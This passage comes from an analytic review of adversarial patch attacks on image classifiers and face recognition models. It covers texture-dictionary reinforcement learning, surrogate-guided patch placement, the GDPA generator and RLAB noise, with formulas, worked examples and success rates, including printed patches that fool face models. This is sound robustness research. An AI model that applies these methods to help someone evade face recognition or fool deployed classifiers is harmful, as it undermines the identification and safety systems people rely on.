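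Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*, object that an attacker can't obtain the whole training set of a real target. Other photographs of the same classes might work instead, but Yang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether they would, because the four networks they attacked were trained on the same ImageNet photographs used to build the dictionary. Chen and colleagues' attack fills the patch with part of an ordinary picture that the target model already assigns to the chosen class, so it needs no dictionary.

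### Five choices per patch

With the dictionary in place, the agent makes five choices for each patch:

1. the vertical position of the patch in the photograph
2. its horizontal position
3. which texture to use
4. the vertical position in the texture at which to cut out the patch
5. the horizontal position of that cut

The last two choices matter because a texture varies across its area. One part of a leopard texture may show a clear group of spots, while another shows only blurred fur.

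A square covering 4% of a 224 × 224 image is about 45 pixels wide and contains 6,075 colour values. The agent replaces these with three choices: the texture and the two coordinates of the cut. If the textures are as large as the photograph, 30 textures still leave about 31 billion combinations of position and content for one patch. Each combination shows the classifier a texture drawn from the chosen class, whereas most settings of 6,075 free colour values would look like static.

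The attacker fixes the size of the square in advance, so the number of patches limits the area and the reward no longer needs the area penalty. The attack starts with one patch, and if it can't find a position and texture that fool the classifier, it leaves its best patch in place and adds another, up to a set maximum.

The attack trains a new agent for each patch it adds. The first agent learns where one patch works best on the clean photograph. The second starts with the first patch already in place, so it faces a different problem with different rewards. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of patches needed varies from image to image. With one agent per patch, the attack can stop as soon as it succeeds. Each agent also has to learn at most five choices, whereas a single agent placing ten patches would have to learn a sequence of 50.

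Because earlier patches never move, however, the attack may miss two positions that work well together but poorly alone. Yang and colleagues' plain version avoids this limitation because one agent places all three rectangles in a single sequence.

### Results on 1,000 images

Yang and colleagues attacked four classifiers on 1,000 randomly selected ImageNet validation images. The untargeted attack on ResNet-50 had a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

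| Untargeted attack on ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 72.8% | – | – |
| Three grey rectangles | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Three coloured rectangles | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Textures, up to four patches of 4% | 0.3% | 5.06% | 1,137 |
| Textures, up to eight patches of 2% | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |

At 0.3% accuracy, ResNet-50 still classified three of the 1,000 images correctly. All the learned attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero, so they differ mainly in patch area and number of queries. Compared with coloured rectangles, textures reduce the area by less than half but the number of queries by about nine tenths.

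The textured attack probably uses fewer queries partly because it stops adding patches once the classifier is wrong. The plain attack can continue past that point, increasing its reward by shrinking its rectangles, and it ends early only when the reward has almost stopped changing. That would explain why it uses nearly its whole query budget on average. The table doesn't show how many queries the plain attack needed to produce its first wrong label.

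For the targeted attack, Yang and colleagues assigned each image a wrong class and allowed 50,000 queries.

| Targeted attack on ResNet-50 | Success rate | Average area | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured rectangles | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Textures, up to ten patches of 2% | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Textures, up to ten patches of 4% | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Textures, up to ten patches of 10% | 100.0% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

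Here the attack usually fails without the textures and almost always works with them. In the last three rows, larger patches cover twice as much of the image but succeed after a quarter of the queries. Dividing the average area by the patch size gives roughly four patches per image in the first of these rows, two and a half in the second and one and a half in the third. These are minimum estimates, since overlapping patches would cover less.

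The other three classifiers (DenseNet-121, ResNeXt-50 and MobileNet-V2) gave similar results. With patches of 4%, targeted attacks succeeded 99.7% to 99.9% of the time, covered 9.6% to 10.4% of the image and used 8,223 to 8,953 queries. All four classifiers are convolutional networks from 2018 or earlier.

The comparison with coloured rectangles doesn't isolate the effect of texture, because the textured attack may also use ten patches instead of three and has no area penalty. A fairer control would run the same procedure with plain squares of the same size and number. The permitted area also matters. *Sparse-RS* (2020), a later patch-attack paper, tested the textured method with a single patch of 40 × 40 pixels, or 3.2% of the image, and targeted success on a ResNet was only 6.0%.

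### What the textures contain

One explanation of why textures work so well is an influential 2018 finding that ImageNet classifiers rely more on an object's texture than on its shape. On this view, a square of leopard fur can affect the classifier's output more than the outline of a dog does.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the finding. The original experiment tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and recorded which object the network named. Burgert and colleagues object that the textures in these images also carried colours, contours and parts of objects, and covered the background as well as the object. They instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 images and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept.

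In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when the image was cut into a 3 × 3 grid and the pieces were shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of an object, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of parts such as an eye or a wheel. Most of the images were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, so the percentages may differ on harder pictures.

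This changes the likely reason PatchAttack works, but not its results. The dictionary comes from the same family of Gram-matrix methods as the disputed images, and the deepest layer used to build it responds to patterns large enough to include small parts of an object. A "texture" of a fish may therefore contain scales, fins and bits of eye in no particular order, and the network may respond to those parts more than to the surface. That would also fit Yang and colleagues' finding that a classifier trained to rely less on texture was as easy to attack as an ordinary one.

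If the attack depends on local shape, newer training methods could weaken it somewhat. In Burgert and colleagues' 6 × 6 test, a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy, and the newer network ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%. This is a guess, because their study did not test patches.

### A new agent for every photograph

PatchAttack trains a new agent for each attack, as do Wei and colleagues and Shu and colleagues. Its agent trains on one photograph and one classifier, and the attacker then discards it, reusing only the dictionary for the next photograph.

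The agent is therefore an optimiser that finds a good patch for one image, as gradient descent does in a white-box attack. Each attack includes training the agent, so a targeted attack takes about 8,600 queries on average, no matter how many images have already been attacked. At the price of $2.40 per thousand predictions that Ilyas and colleagues cited, that is about $21 per image.

The number of queries also limits how much an agent can learn before the attack ends, because the agent updates its parameters only after each batch of queries. Yang and colleagues recommended a batch of 400 for the untargeted attacks in *Sparse-RS*. If they used the same batch size in their own experiments, the average of 983 queries amounts to about two and a half batches, shared between the agents for one or two patches. Many agents would then have made at most one update before the attack succeeded. Success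 would be due mostly to the dictionary, since several hundred nearly random draws from it often include a texture that works. A random walk through the same textures indeed reached a similar accuracy, though with more queries.

The agent has more chances to learn in targeted attacks. *Sparse-RS* reports doubling the batch size in Yang and colleagues' published code to 1,000 for these attacks, so the original size appears to be 500. At that size, 8,643 queries allow about 17 updates per photograph, or roughly seven for each patch.

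## How can position and pixels be chosen together?

PatchAttack's agent can test a position and a texture with one query because the textures already exist. Choosing the pixels freely is harder, since a pattern made for one position may fail in another. Wei and colleagues studied this dependence in 1,000 face photographs before designing their attack.

### Patterns that fit one place

First they fixed a patch next to a facial feature, such as an eye or an eyebrow, and used a white-box optimiser to set its pixels. The patterns came to look like the nearby feature with its shape changed. A patch beside the left eye, for example, came to resemble an eye, but not that of the person in the photograph. They then tried each finished pattern at every permitted position on the face. The positions that still produced the chosen wrong identity were close to the original one, and the model's confidence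 in that identity fell as the patch moved away.

Wei and colleagues illustrate each half of the experiment with two examples and give no totals, so it's unclear how strong the effect is across the 1,000 faces. Later in the paper, they shift finished patches of 25 × 30 pixels and count any wrong identity as a success. Against the face model FaceNet, success stayed at 96.65% after a shift of two pixels and fell to 90.59% after three and 79.24% after five. Against another face model, ArcFace50, it fell from 72.09% to 53.11% after a five-pixel shift. Shifting a patch by a sixth of its width therefore lowered success by 17 to 19 percentage points, though most of the patches that had worked still did.

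Some of the clustering may come from the face rather than the pattern. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (Wei, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) tested fixed patterns, such as cartoon stickers, that nobody had optimised for a particular place. It tried them at a grid of positions on each of 100 faces. The positions that fooled the face models again formed clusters, which partly overlapped across models trained with four different loss functions. So a pattern made beside an eyebrow may work there partly because that area is sensitive to almost any patch. But sensitive areas can't explain why, in Lu and colleagues' work on robot controllers, a finished patch failed in three corners of the image where newly made patches succeeded.

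If a patch's best pattern and best position depend on each other, an attacker who settles one first may get stuck. Wei and colleagues raise this objection to Rao and colleagues' attack, which alternates between adjusting the pixels and moving the patch by two pixels. Once the pattern suits its current position, every small move seems to weaken the attack, even if a much better position exists on the other side of the image.

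### Six numbers instead of 2,250

A patch of 25 × 30 pixels has 2,250 colour values. Wei and colleagues' agent doesn't choose any of them. It chooses the patch's two coordinates, a weight for each surrogate model and a step size, which is one of 20 values from 0.01 to 0.20. With three surrogates, this makes six numbers. The surrogates' gradients then determine the pixels through 150 rounds of

```
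L      =  ρ1 × loss1 + ρ2 × loss2 + ρ3 × loss3
g_new  =  μ × g_old + ∇L / |∇L|
p_new  =  p_old + ε × sign(g_new)
```

Here ρ1 to ρ3 are the weights, which add up to 1, and ε is the step size. In an untargeted attack, each loss is 1 minus that surrogate's confidence in the correct identity. The second line divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values and adds part of the previous direction, so that a single unusual gradient has less effect on the search. The third line moves every pixel value inside the patch up or down by ε. The procedure applies a known white-box method, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, to a weighted group of models.

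The weights matter because the same pixel change can raise one surrogate's loss and lower another's. Suppose there are two surrogates, and brightening a pixel raises the first one's loss at a rate of 0.6 and lowers the second's at a rate of 0.4. With equal weights, the combined rate is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1, so the pixel gets brighter. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the rate is 0.18 − 0.28 = −0.10, so the pixel gets darker. (This ignores the momentum term.) A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse the direction in which many pixels change. The agent looks for weights that make the combined surrogates behave like the target model, whose gradients it can't access.

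The step size doesn't limit how much a pixel's value can change over the 150 rounds. If values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest step, 0.01, can cross the whole range in 100 rounds. A large step can cross it in five but can't make fine adjustments.

Each time a new position is drawn, the attack uses the surrogates to compute a new pattern for it, so the patch can move from the forehead to a cheek without keeping a pattern that only suited the forehead. This computation runs on the attacker's own machine. Before each query, 150 rounds on three surrogates require 450 gradient computations, so an attack that succeeds after 11 queries has used about 5,000.

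### How one network makes three kinds of choice

The agent is a U-Net, a type of network whose output has the same height and width as its input image. It produces one map per surrogate, and all the choices come from these maps. This small example has two surrogates and only four possible positions:

| | Forehead | Left cheek | Right cheek | Chin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for surrogate 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
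| Map for surrogate 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Probability of the position | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | – |

For the position, a softmax turns each map into probabilities, and the agent averages these probabilities across the maps. The forehead's probability is 0.71 in map 1 and 0.10 in map 2, so its average is 0.40. The agent then draws one position from the averaged probabilities.

For the weights, the agent applies a softmax to the two averages, 0.5 and 1.5, and gets 0.27 and 0.73. It then draws the actual weights from two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) centred on these values. Adding the same positive number to every entry of a map leaves the position probabilities unchanged but increases that surrogate's weight. The network can therefore adjust position and weights separately, although both come from the same maps.

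One more network layer converts the position probabilities into a probability for each of the 20 permitted step sizes, and the agent draws a step size according to these probabilities.

Wei and colleagues designed the shared maps to exploit the link between position and pattern, but the agent then draws the three kinds of choice from them independently. If the forehead worked only with one set of weights and the chin only with another, the policy couldn't express that rule, because the weights it draws can't depend on the position it has drawn. PatchAttack's agent can express such rules, since it feeds each choice into the next one. In Wei and colleagues' attack, pattern and position match mainly because the attack uses the surrogates to optimise the pixels at the drawn position.

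After every five draws, the agent updates its parameters by REINFORCE, with one term for each kind of choice:

```
∇J ≈ 1/5 × Σ over 5 draws of
     R × [ ∇ln π(position) + ∇ln π(weights) + ∇ln π(step) ]
```

The formula has no baseline, which with only five draws probably makes learning noisier than it has to be.

It is unclear how widely the agent explores the weights, because Wei and colleagues set the spread of the bell curves to 0.01 but define that number in two ways. In their formula it is a standard deviation, so most draws for a weight centred on 0.33 would fall between 0.31 and 0.35, too close together for the agent to learn much from five queries. But they describe it as a variance, which would put most draws between 0.13 and 0.53.

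### Success on four face models

Wei and colleagues attacked each of four openly available face models, using the other three as surrogates. The models compared each photograph with a database of 5,752 people and named the most similar person. An untargeted attack therefore succeeded if the model named any of the other 5,751 people.

| Target model | Untargeted success | Queries | Targeted success | Queries |
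|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 96.65% | 11 | 72.83% | 27 |
| ArcFace34 | 72.86% | 18 | 50.28% | 66 |
| ArcFace50 | 72.09% | 27 | 49.50% | 36 |
| CosFace50 | 62.50% | 23 | 40.08% | 77 |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and a failed attack can use up to 250 queries. Success on a commercial face recognition service was lower, at 52.19% for untargeted attacks and 37.56% for targeted ones.

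The 11 queries on FaceNet are just over two batches of five, so the agent has usually made at most two updates by then. Most of this result probably comes from the surrogates' gradients and from trying a few different positions. Targeted attacks on CosFace50 allow about 15 updates, so learning has more chance to contribute there.

The choice of surrogates had a large effect. Untargeted attacks on CosFace50 succeeded 11.47% of the time with FaceNet as the only surrogate, 33.45% with ArcFace50 alone, and 62.50% with the three surrogates together. ArcFace50 and CosFace50 share an underlying network design, and Wei and colleagues suggest that such similarity helps an attack transfer.

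When Wei and colleagues counted where the patches ended up, the small area between the eyebrows held the largest share, with 42.55% for FaceNet, 58.32% for ArcFace50 and 54.36% for CosFace50. The forehead came second, with 25% to 40%. They attribute this to the area between the eyebrows being close to the eyes and eyebrows, which the patch was not allowed to cover. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports a similar pattern for patches on the forehead. Trimming the top of such a patch made little difference, but removing the strip just above the eyebrows almost eliminated the effect.

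Six numbers can't describe every useful pattern, so refining the pixels directly can improve the patch. Wei and colleagues kept the finished patch's position and refined its pixels with a method that estimates gradients from queries to the target. Against FaceNet, targeted success rose from 72.83% to 87.37%, but the average number of queries rose from 27 to 1,311. Untargeted success rose by only one percentage point, to 97.73%, with 834 queries. The same refinement from a random start did worse and needed more queries (50.52% with 2,874 queries in the targeted case), so the agent's patch was a useful starting point.

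Wei and colleagues also tested printed patches on people for whom the digital attack had already succeeded, and measured the share of video frames in which the model misidentified the person. For untargeted attacks on FaceNet, the share was 100% with the person facing the camera, 92.31% with the head turned by 25 degrees and 36.36% at 45 degrees. On CosFace50, it was 61.95% with the person facing the camera.

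### How much comes from position alone

Wei and colleagues tested which choices matter by first letting the agent learn only the position, with equal surrogate weights and a step size of 0.1. The average success rate was 69.80%. It rose when the agent also learned the weights, and rose again by a smaller amount when it learned the step size too. The number of queries hardly changed.

The paper describes the gain from the weights as great. The full method's untargeted success rates average 76.0% over the four open models, compared with 69.80% for the version that learns only position. If both averages cover the same attacks, learning the weights and step size adds about six points. Position looks like the most important of the agent's choices, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Even the position-only version uses the surrogates to make a new pattern for every draw, so its success rate also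 reflects optimised pixels. The experiment lacks a comparison with an agent that learns the weights and step size while the patch stays in one fixed place.

### A generator that makes the patch in one pass

Wei and colleagues' agent starts its search again for every photograph. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA), Li and Ji (2021) instead trained one network on thousands of images, then used it on new ones without further search.

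The network begins with an encoder, which condenses the image into a list of features. Two separate parts, called heads, read this list. One head outputs the patch's coordinates and the other its pixels:

```
(lx, ly)  =  tanh( location head(features) / β )
pattern   =  0.5 × tanh( pattern head(features) ) + 0.5
```

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Location (0, 0) is the centre of the image, and coordinates near −1 or 1 are near its edges. In the second line, the same function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.

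To train both heads by gradient, Li and Ji had to get around the problem that a patch normally jumps from one whole pixel to the next. Their solution is to allow fractions of a pixel. In a single row of an image, a mask for a patch one pixel wide moves like this:

```
no shift               0    1.0   0     0
0.3 pixels right       0    0.7   0.3   0
0.4 pixels right       0    0.6   0.4   0
1 pixel right          0    0     1.0   0
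```

Bilinear interpolation divides each shifted pixel of the mask between its neighbours in proportion to how close they are, and does the same for the pattern. This lets the attacker compute how a tiny movement of the patch changes the wrong answer's score. Suppose the score rises at a rate of 2 as the mask increases in the third column and at a rate of 1 as it increases in the second. Moving the patch right decreases the mask in the second column by as much as it increases it in the third, so the score changes at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 per pixel, and the location head should move the patch right.

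This derivative compares only neighbouring positions, so for a single image it could lead to a poor local choice, as with Rao and colleagues' two-pixel moves. But GDPA's network is trained on thousands of images, so it can learn, for example, that patches near the eyes tend to work.

During training, the patched image goes through the target model, and the gradient of the target's error flows back through the shift to both heads. The two heads therefore adapt to each other. The generator also outputs one position and one pattern per image, which avoids the mismatch problem of drawing them independently. On faces, the patches came to look like eyes, noses or mouths and lay close to the real features, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' observation.

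Kimhi and colleagues cite Li and Ji's GDPA as evidence that placement and texture are tightly coupled. The GDPA experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them moves a finished pattern to a new place.

The pattern head produces an image only as large as the patch, and the shift then moves it into place. When Li and Ji had the head produce an image as large as the whole photograph instead, the success rate fell from 46.3% to 24.9% on faces and from 96.3% to 63.8% on ImageNet. They suspect that the larger output is harder to optimise.

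### Where GDPA wins and where it loses

Li and Ji tested GDPA on three image datasets: faces of ten people, American traffic signs and ImageNet. The targets were the face network VGGFace, a small traffic sign network with three convolutional layers, and VGG19, a classifier from 2014. A separate setting makes the patch partly transparent, but the patches in these tests were solid.

The rival attacks were LAVAN, an earlier method that trains patterns at random locations, and two versions of the rectangular occlusion attack. The occlusion attack first finds the place where a plain grey rectangle does the most damage, then optimises the pixels there. Li and Ji object that the best place for a grey rectangle may not be the best place for the finished pattern. All the rival attacks ran for 50 iterations per image.

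Each cell gives GDPA's success rate, followed by that of the best rival.

| Images and goal | 1% of pixels | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, untargeted | 39.6 / 37.1 | 64.1 / 63.0 | 91.3 / 89.4 | 94.3 / 93.9 |
| Traffic signs, targeted | 33.9 / 32.2 | 50.4 / 48.1 | 77.5 / 80.9 | 92.8 / 91.7 |
| Faces, untargeted | 46.3 / 38.3 | 76.4 / 64.5 | 88.4 / 86.0 | 99.5 / 99.6 |
| Faces, targeted | 50.5 / 48.2 | 83.4 / 76.7 | 95.5 / 91.1 | 99.8 / 99.3 |
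| ImageNet, untargeted | 96.3 / 94.8 | 96.9 / 95.3 | 99.7 / 99.2 | 99.8 / 99.9 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 89.3 / 86.3 | 94.4 / 93.8 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.8 |

GDPA has the highest rate in 20 of the 24 cells. It loses three of the others by 0.1 points. Its one clear loss is on traffic signs with a targeted 5% patch, where LAVAN reached 80.9% and GDPA 77.5%. Its largest lead is 11.9 points, on faces with an untargeted 2% patch. When the patch covers 10% of the pixels, nearly every attack succeeds and the methods differ very little.

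The traffic sign results deserve some caution. According to the paper's appendix, the test set was 40 stop signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points and LAVAN's lead would be little more than one sign. But the reported rates aren't multiples of 2.5%, so they must come from repeated runs or a different set of images.

On faces, an attacker who uses one good position for every image can get most of GDPA's advantage over random placement. With untargeted patches of 2%, random placement gave 58.8% and the learned positions 76.4%. Li and Ji also tested 25 fixed positions, and the best, near the eyes, reached 73.9%. Adapting the position to each photograph therefore added only 2.5 points, or about 12 of the 470 test images. They had cropped and resized the photographs, so the eyes were probably in roughly the same part of most images. Choosing a position for each photograph might help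 more when the object can be anywhere in it, but Li and Ji ran the comparison only on faces.

Their tests of the setting β also suggest that a 5% patch near the middle of a face works almost as well as one in a learned position. β controls how easily the location head can move the patch away from the centre. With β at 100, the patch ended up in the corners of the image, and the success rate on faces was 15.6%. At 3,000, their standard setting, the rate was 88.4%. At 7,000, the patch stayed near the centre of most images, and the rate was still 87.9%. Random placement gave 82.7%.

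Some newer attacks still choose the position before the pixels. *IAP* (2025), which aims to make patches that people won't notice, selects a location and then optimises the pixels there, starting from the image's own.

### Access, cost and reuse

The two methods suit attackers in different situations.

| | Reinforcement learning agent | GDPA generator |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Its scores | Its gradients, during training |
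| Other models needed | Surrogates for the same task | None |
| Work before the first attack | None, given the surrogates | 30 passes through a training set |
| Work per image | New agent, queries and surrogate gradients | One forward pass |
| What carries over to the next image | The surrogates | The whole generator |
| Change of target model or chosen answer | Possible at once | New training |

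GDPA's main practical advantage is its speed on new images. It produced patches for 470 face photographs in 2.76 seconds, against 108 seconds for a standard attack with 50 gradient steps per image and 129 to 249 seconds for the two versions of the rectangular occlusion attack. These times exclude training, which on the face data takes 30 passes through 3,178 photographs, or about 95,000 gradient computations on the target. An iterative attack with 50 steps per image would use the same number on about 1,900 photographs, four times as many as in the test set, so the generator saves gradient computations only if the attacker has more images than that. Adversarial training does, because it uses fresh attacks on a large number of images, and Li and Ji designed GDPA partly for this use.

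The success rates of GDPA and Wei and colleagues' attack are hard to compare fairly. Wei and colleagues ran GDPA against three of their own face models before and after a defence. Adding the reported drops in success rate to the rates after the defence gives original rates of about 100% on FaceNet, 88% on ArcFace50 and 73% on CosFace50, all higher than those of their own attack. But GDPA could use the target's gradients, and according to Wei and colleagues it usually placed its patches on key facial features, which their own agent had to avoid.

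In a later test, Wei, Ruan and colleagues gave GDPA a fixed pattern and let it learn only the position. Its success rate was 10.9% on FaceNet, 17.5% on a version of ArcFace and 17.3% on a version of CosFace. The two studies used different networks for ArcFace and CosFace, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier results, but the gap is so wide that GDPA's success probably depends mostly on the pattern.

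### When the permitted places are separate

If a patch may only be placed on the forehead or cheeks, the permitted positions form separate regions. Wei and colleagues' agent can jump between them, because it can sample a position on the forehead in one query and one on a cheek in the next. GDPA's location head has to slide the patch from one region to another across the eyes and nose, where it isn't allowed. The attacker could move a forbidden output to the nearest permitted position, but then the gradient would no longer match the patch's actual movement, and the pattern might not suit the new position.

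Wei and colleagues attribute the difficulty to GDPA's continuous coordinates, but a later attack by Wei, Ruan and colleagues also uses continuous coordinates and still keeps patches off the facial features. For each photograph, its network outputs five bell curves over position and angle instead of a single position. The curves can cover several separate regions at once, and a term in the training objective rewards a wide spread to stop them from shrinking to one point.

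Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, handle forbidden regions by cutting off any part of a patch that overlaps them. They attack face recognition models that use near-infrared images. The patches have no pattern and only darken the skin in the infrared image, so the attack chooses position and shape together instead of position and pixels. Each patch is described by a centre point and a set of distances from it to the outline. The attack needs only the model's scores because it searches by differential evolution, which repeatedly combines and alters a population of candidates and keeps the better ones. Xie and colleagues report an average success rate of 82.46% in physical tests, against 64.18% for an earlier attack with patterned glasses. Since the two attacks also use different materials, the difference doesn't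 measure the benefit of choosing position and shape together.

### Training on one model and querying another

The attack with five bell curves also combines a reusable network, like GDPA's, with black-box queries, like the reinforcement learning agent's, but it chooses only the position and keeps the pattern fixed. Wei, Ruan and colleagues train the network on a surrogate model, then start a search on the target model from the network's output.

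With FaceNet as the surrogate and no queries to the target, the learned positions fooled ArcFace on 12.7% of 1,000 faces and CosFace on 17.5%. When Wei, Ruan and colleagues used queries to adjust the curves with natural evolution strategies, success rose to 53.2% on ArcFace and 65.5% on CosFace, with 571 and 371 queries on average. What the network learned on one model therefore transferred poorly to another, but it could still serve as a starting point.

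Wei, Ruan and colleagues also tried the attack on newer classifiers, which neither of the two main methods had been tested on. On ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 68.8% to 27.5%, but that of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 only from 78.2% to 61.4%. They conclude that transformers are more robust to such patches. However, the starting positions came from a surrogate, Inception-v3, which is a convolutional network like ResNet-50, so they may have suited ResNet-50 better.

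## How is the strength of the perturbation controlled?

Researchers use "strength" for at least four properties of an attack: how far each pixel value changes, how opaque the patch is, how much of the image it covers, and how many patches or steps the attack uses. Limiting one of these properties can leave the others unrestricted, so an attack that is weak in one respect can still be strong in another.

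### Four properties and one distance

The L2 distance combines three of the four. For a patch on a photograph, it is roughly

```
L2  =  α × d × √(a × n)
```

Here α is the opacity (1 for a solid patch), d is the typical difference between the pattern and the photograph underneath, a is the share of the image that the patch covers, and n is the number of colour values in the image. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a solid patch over 3% of it replaces about 4,516 of them. If each changes by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 distance is 0.4 × √4,516, or about 27.

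| Change to the image | Share of image | Change per value | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solid patch | 3% | 0.4 | 27 |
| The same patch at half opacity | 3% | 0.2 | 13 |
| Half opacity, four times the area | 12% | 0.2 | 27 |
| Three separate solid patches of 1% each | 3% | 0.4 | 27 |
| One solid patch of 7 × 7 pixels | 0.1% | 0.4 | 5 |
| An even change to the whole image | 100% | 0.013 | 5 |

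In the last row, each value changes by only about 3 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, but the L2 distance is the same as for the small solid patch above it. The distance is proportional to opacity but only to the square root of area, so halving the opacity halves the distance, while halving the area reduces it by only 29%. The formula doesn't include the number of patches, although three small patches let the attacker choose three positions instead of one.

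A cap on the number of steps limits the perturbation only if each step is small. Wei and colleagues' attack on faces learns its step size, which is never small enough for this. Other attacks control the patch's area instead. Yang and colleagues' plain PatchAttack penalizes area, and PatchBandit grows its patch gradually.

### Partly transparent patches

GDPA, Li and Ji's trained generator, has a setting for opacity. It multiplies the mask A in the patch equation by a number α between 0 and 1:

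```
x_adv  =  (1 - αA) * x  +  αA * p
```

Suppose a pixel value is 0.9 in the photograph and 0.1 in the pattern. At α = 0.6, the blended value is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, a change of 0.48, whereas fully replacing the pixel would change it by 0.8. Blending can't change any value by more than α, and it is stricter than simply capping the change at α. At α = 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 can move only between 0.45 and 0.55, rather than the 0.4 to 0.6 that a cap of 0.1 would allow, because the pattern's own values must stay between 0 and 1.

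On faces, GDPA's success rate rose with opacity (α) for every patch size that Li and Ji tested. Patches covering 5% or 10% of the image came close to their highest success rate once α reached 0.6. Li and Ji conclude that a large enough patch can be less visible and still succeed. This is reasonable, but at α = 0.6 the pattern still contributes more to each pixel it covers than the photograph does. They also suggest that a small α can make a patch imperceptible, but their results show that such a patch would succeed less often.

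The same results suggest that a large, faint patch is more effective than a small, solid one at the same L2 distance. If the typical difference d is 0.4, a 5% patch at α = 0.6 has an L2 distance of about 21, and a solid 2% patch has one of about 22. In the untargeted test, the solid 2% patch fooled the face model 76.4% of the time. The 5% patch fooled it 88.4% of the time when solid, and its success rate was already near its maximum at α = 0.6. This comparison assumes the same d for both patches, but a generator could partly offset low opacity by choosing more extreme colours.

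Li and Ji also tested an extreme version of GDPA that changes the whole image very slightly. It changed no pixel value by more than 6/255 (about 0.024) and fooled the face model 82.6% of the time. Such a change has an L2 distance of at most 9.1, less than half that of the solid 2% patch, yet it succeeded more often. But the attacker must control every pixel, which gives up the main practical advantage of a patch.

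These numbers don't measure how noticeable a change is to people. A change of 0.05 may be obvious on a plain wall but invisible on gravel. *IAP* therefore penalises perceptible changes in its loss, uses an update rule that favours keeping colours constant, and takes human vision into account when choosing the patch's location. According to the paper, the resulting patches get past several defences that search for conspicuous regions.

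### RLAB adds noise to scattered squares

In most of these attacks, the attacker sets the strength in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a reinforcement learning agent that gradually adds distortion until the classifier makes a mistake. The method, RLAB, divides a 224 × 224 image into 12,544 squares (112 × 112) of 2 × 2 pixels each. The standard distortion is Gaussian noise, which shifts each value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve.

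RLAB adds noise to many tiny grid squares scattered over the image. Its papers call these squares "patches", but they don't form an adversarial patch in the usual sense. The noise can't be printed as a single sticker, so the attacker has to edit the image file.

At each step, RLAB tests how the classifier's confidence in the correct class changes if one square receives noise, or if one noisy square goes back to its original pixels. Suppose this confidence is now 70% and the grid has only five squares:

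| Square | Noisy now? | Confidence if noise is added | Confidence if noise is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 69% | 71% |
| B | Yes | 66% | 78% |
| C | No | 64% | – |
| D | No | 69% | – |
| E | No | 62% | – |

RLAB sorts the squares into two lists. In the list for adding noise, E comes first and C second, because noise there lowers confidence most. In the list for removing noise, A comes before B, because the noise on A contributes almost nothing. (RLAB also divides each effect by the change in L2 distance, which this example omits.) The agent then decides only how many squares to take from the top of each list. If it chooses to add two and remove one, E and C receive noise and A is restored. The combined effect of several changes may differ from the sum of their separate effects, so the next step begins by testing the squares again.

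In the earlier version of the attack, described in *Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023), the agent chose a single number N. The attack added noise to N + 1 squares and removed it from N, for a net gain of one noisy square per step. In the 2025 version, the agent chooses both numbers, but it must add noise to more squares than it clears, and to no more than eight. That leaves at most 36 possible actions, however many squares the image has.

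Sarkar and colleagues compare the removal step to taking back a move in a board game. RLAB can undo a bad choice later, so it looks only one step ahead, whereas a chess program has to look many moves ahead because it can't take a move back. Each decision therefore takes much less computation than a tree search, but RLAB isn't guaranteed to find the best set of squares.

### A reward per unit of distortion

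PatchAttack subtracts a penalty from its reward, while RLAB divides by the cost:

```
PD      =  -1/ln(1/p_true) + 1/ln(1/p_2) + 1/ln(1/p_3) + ...
reward  =  (change in PD) / (change in L2 distance)
```

PD stands for "probability dilution" and rises as probability moves from the true class to the others. In the formula, p_2 is the probability of the second-best class, p_3 that of the third, and so on up to a number the attacker sets. Suppose the true class falls from 80% to 60% and the second-best class rises from 10% to 30%. Counting only these two classes, PD goes from −4.05 to −1.13, a gain of 2.92. The reward is 14.6 if the step added 0.2 to the L2 distance, and 7.3 if it added 0.4. For a targeted attack, the formula uses the probability of the chosen class, and the agent looks for squares where noise raises that probability most.

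The formula's first term grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches 1. Lowering that probability from 99.9% to 99% raises PD by 900, while lowering it from 55% to 45% raises PD by only 0.42, even though the second drop is far more likely to change the label.

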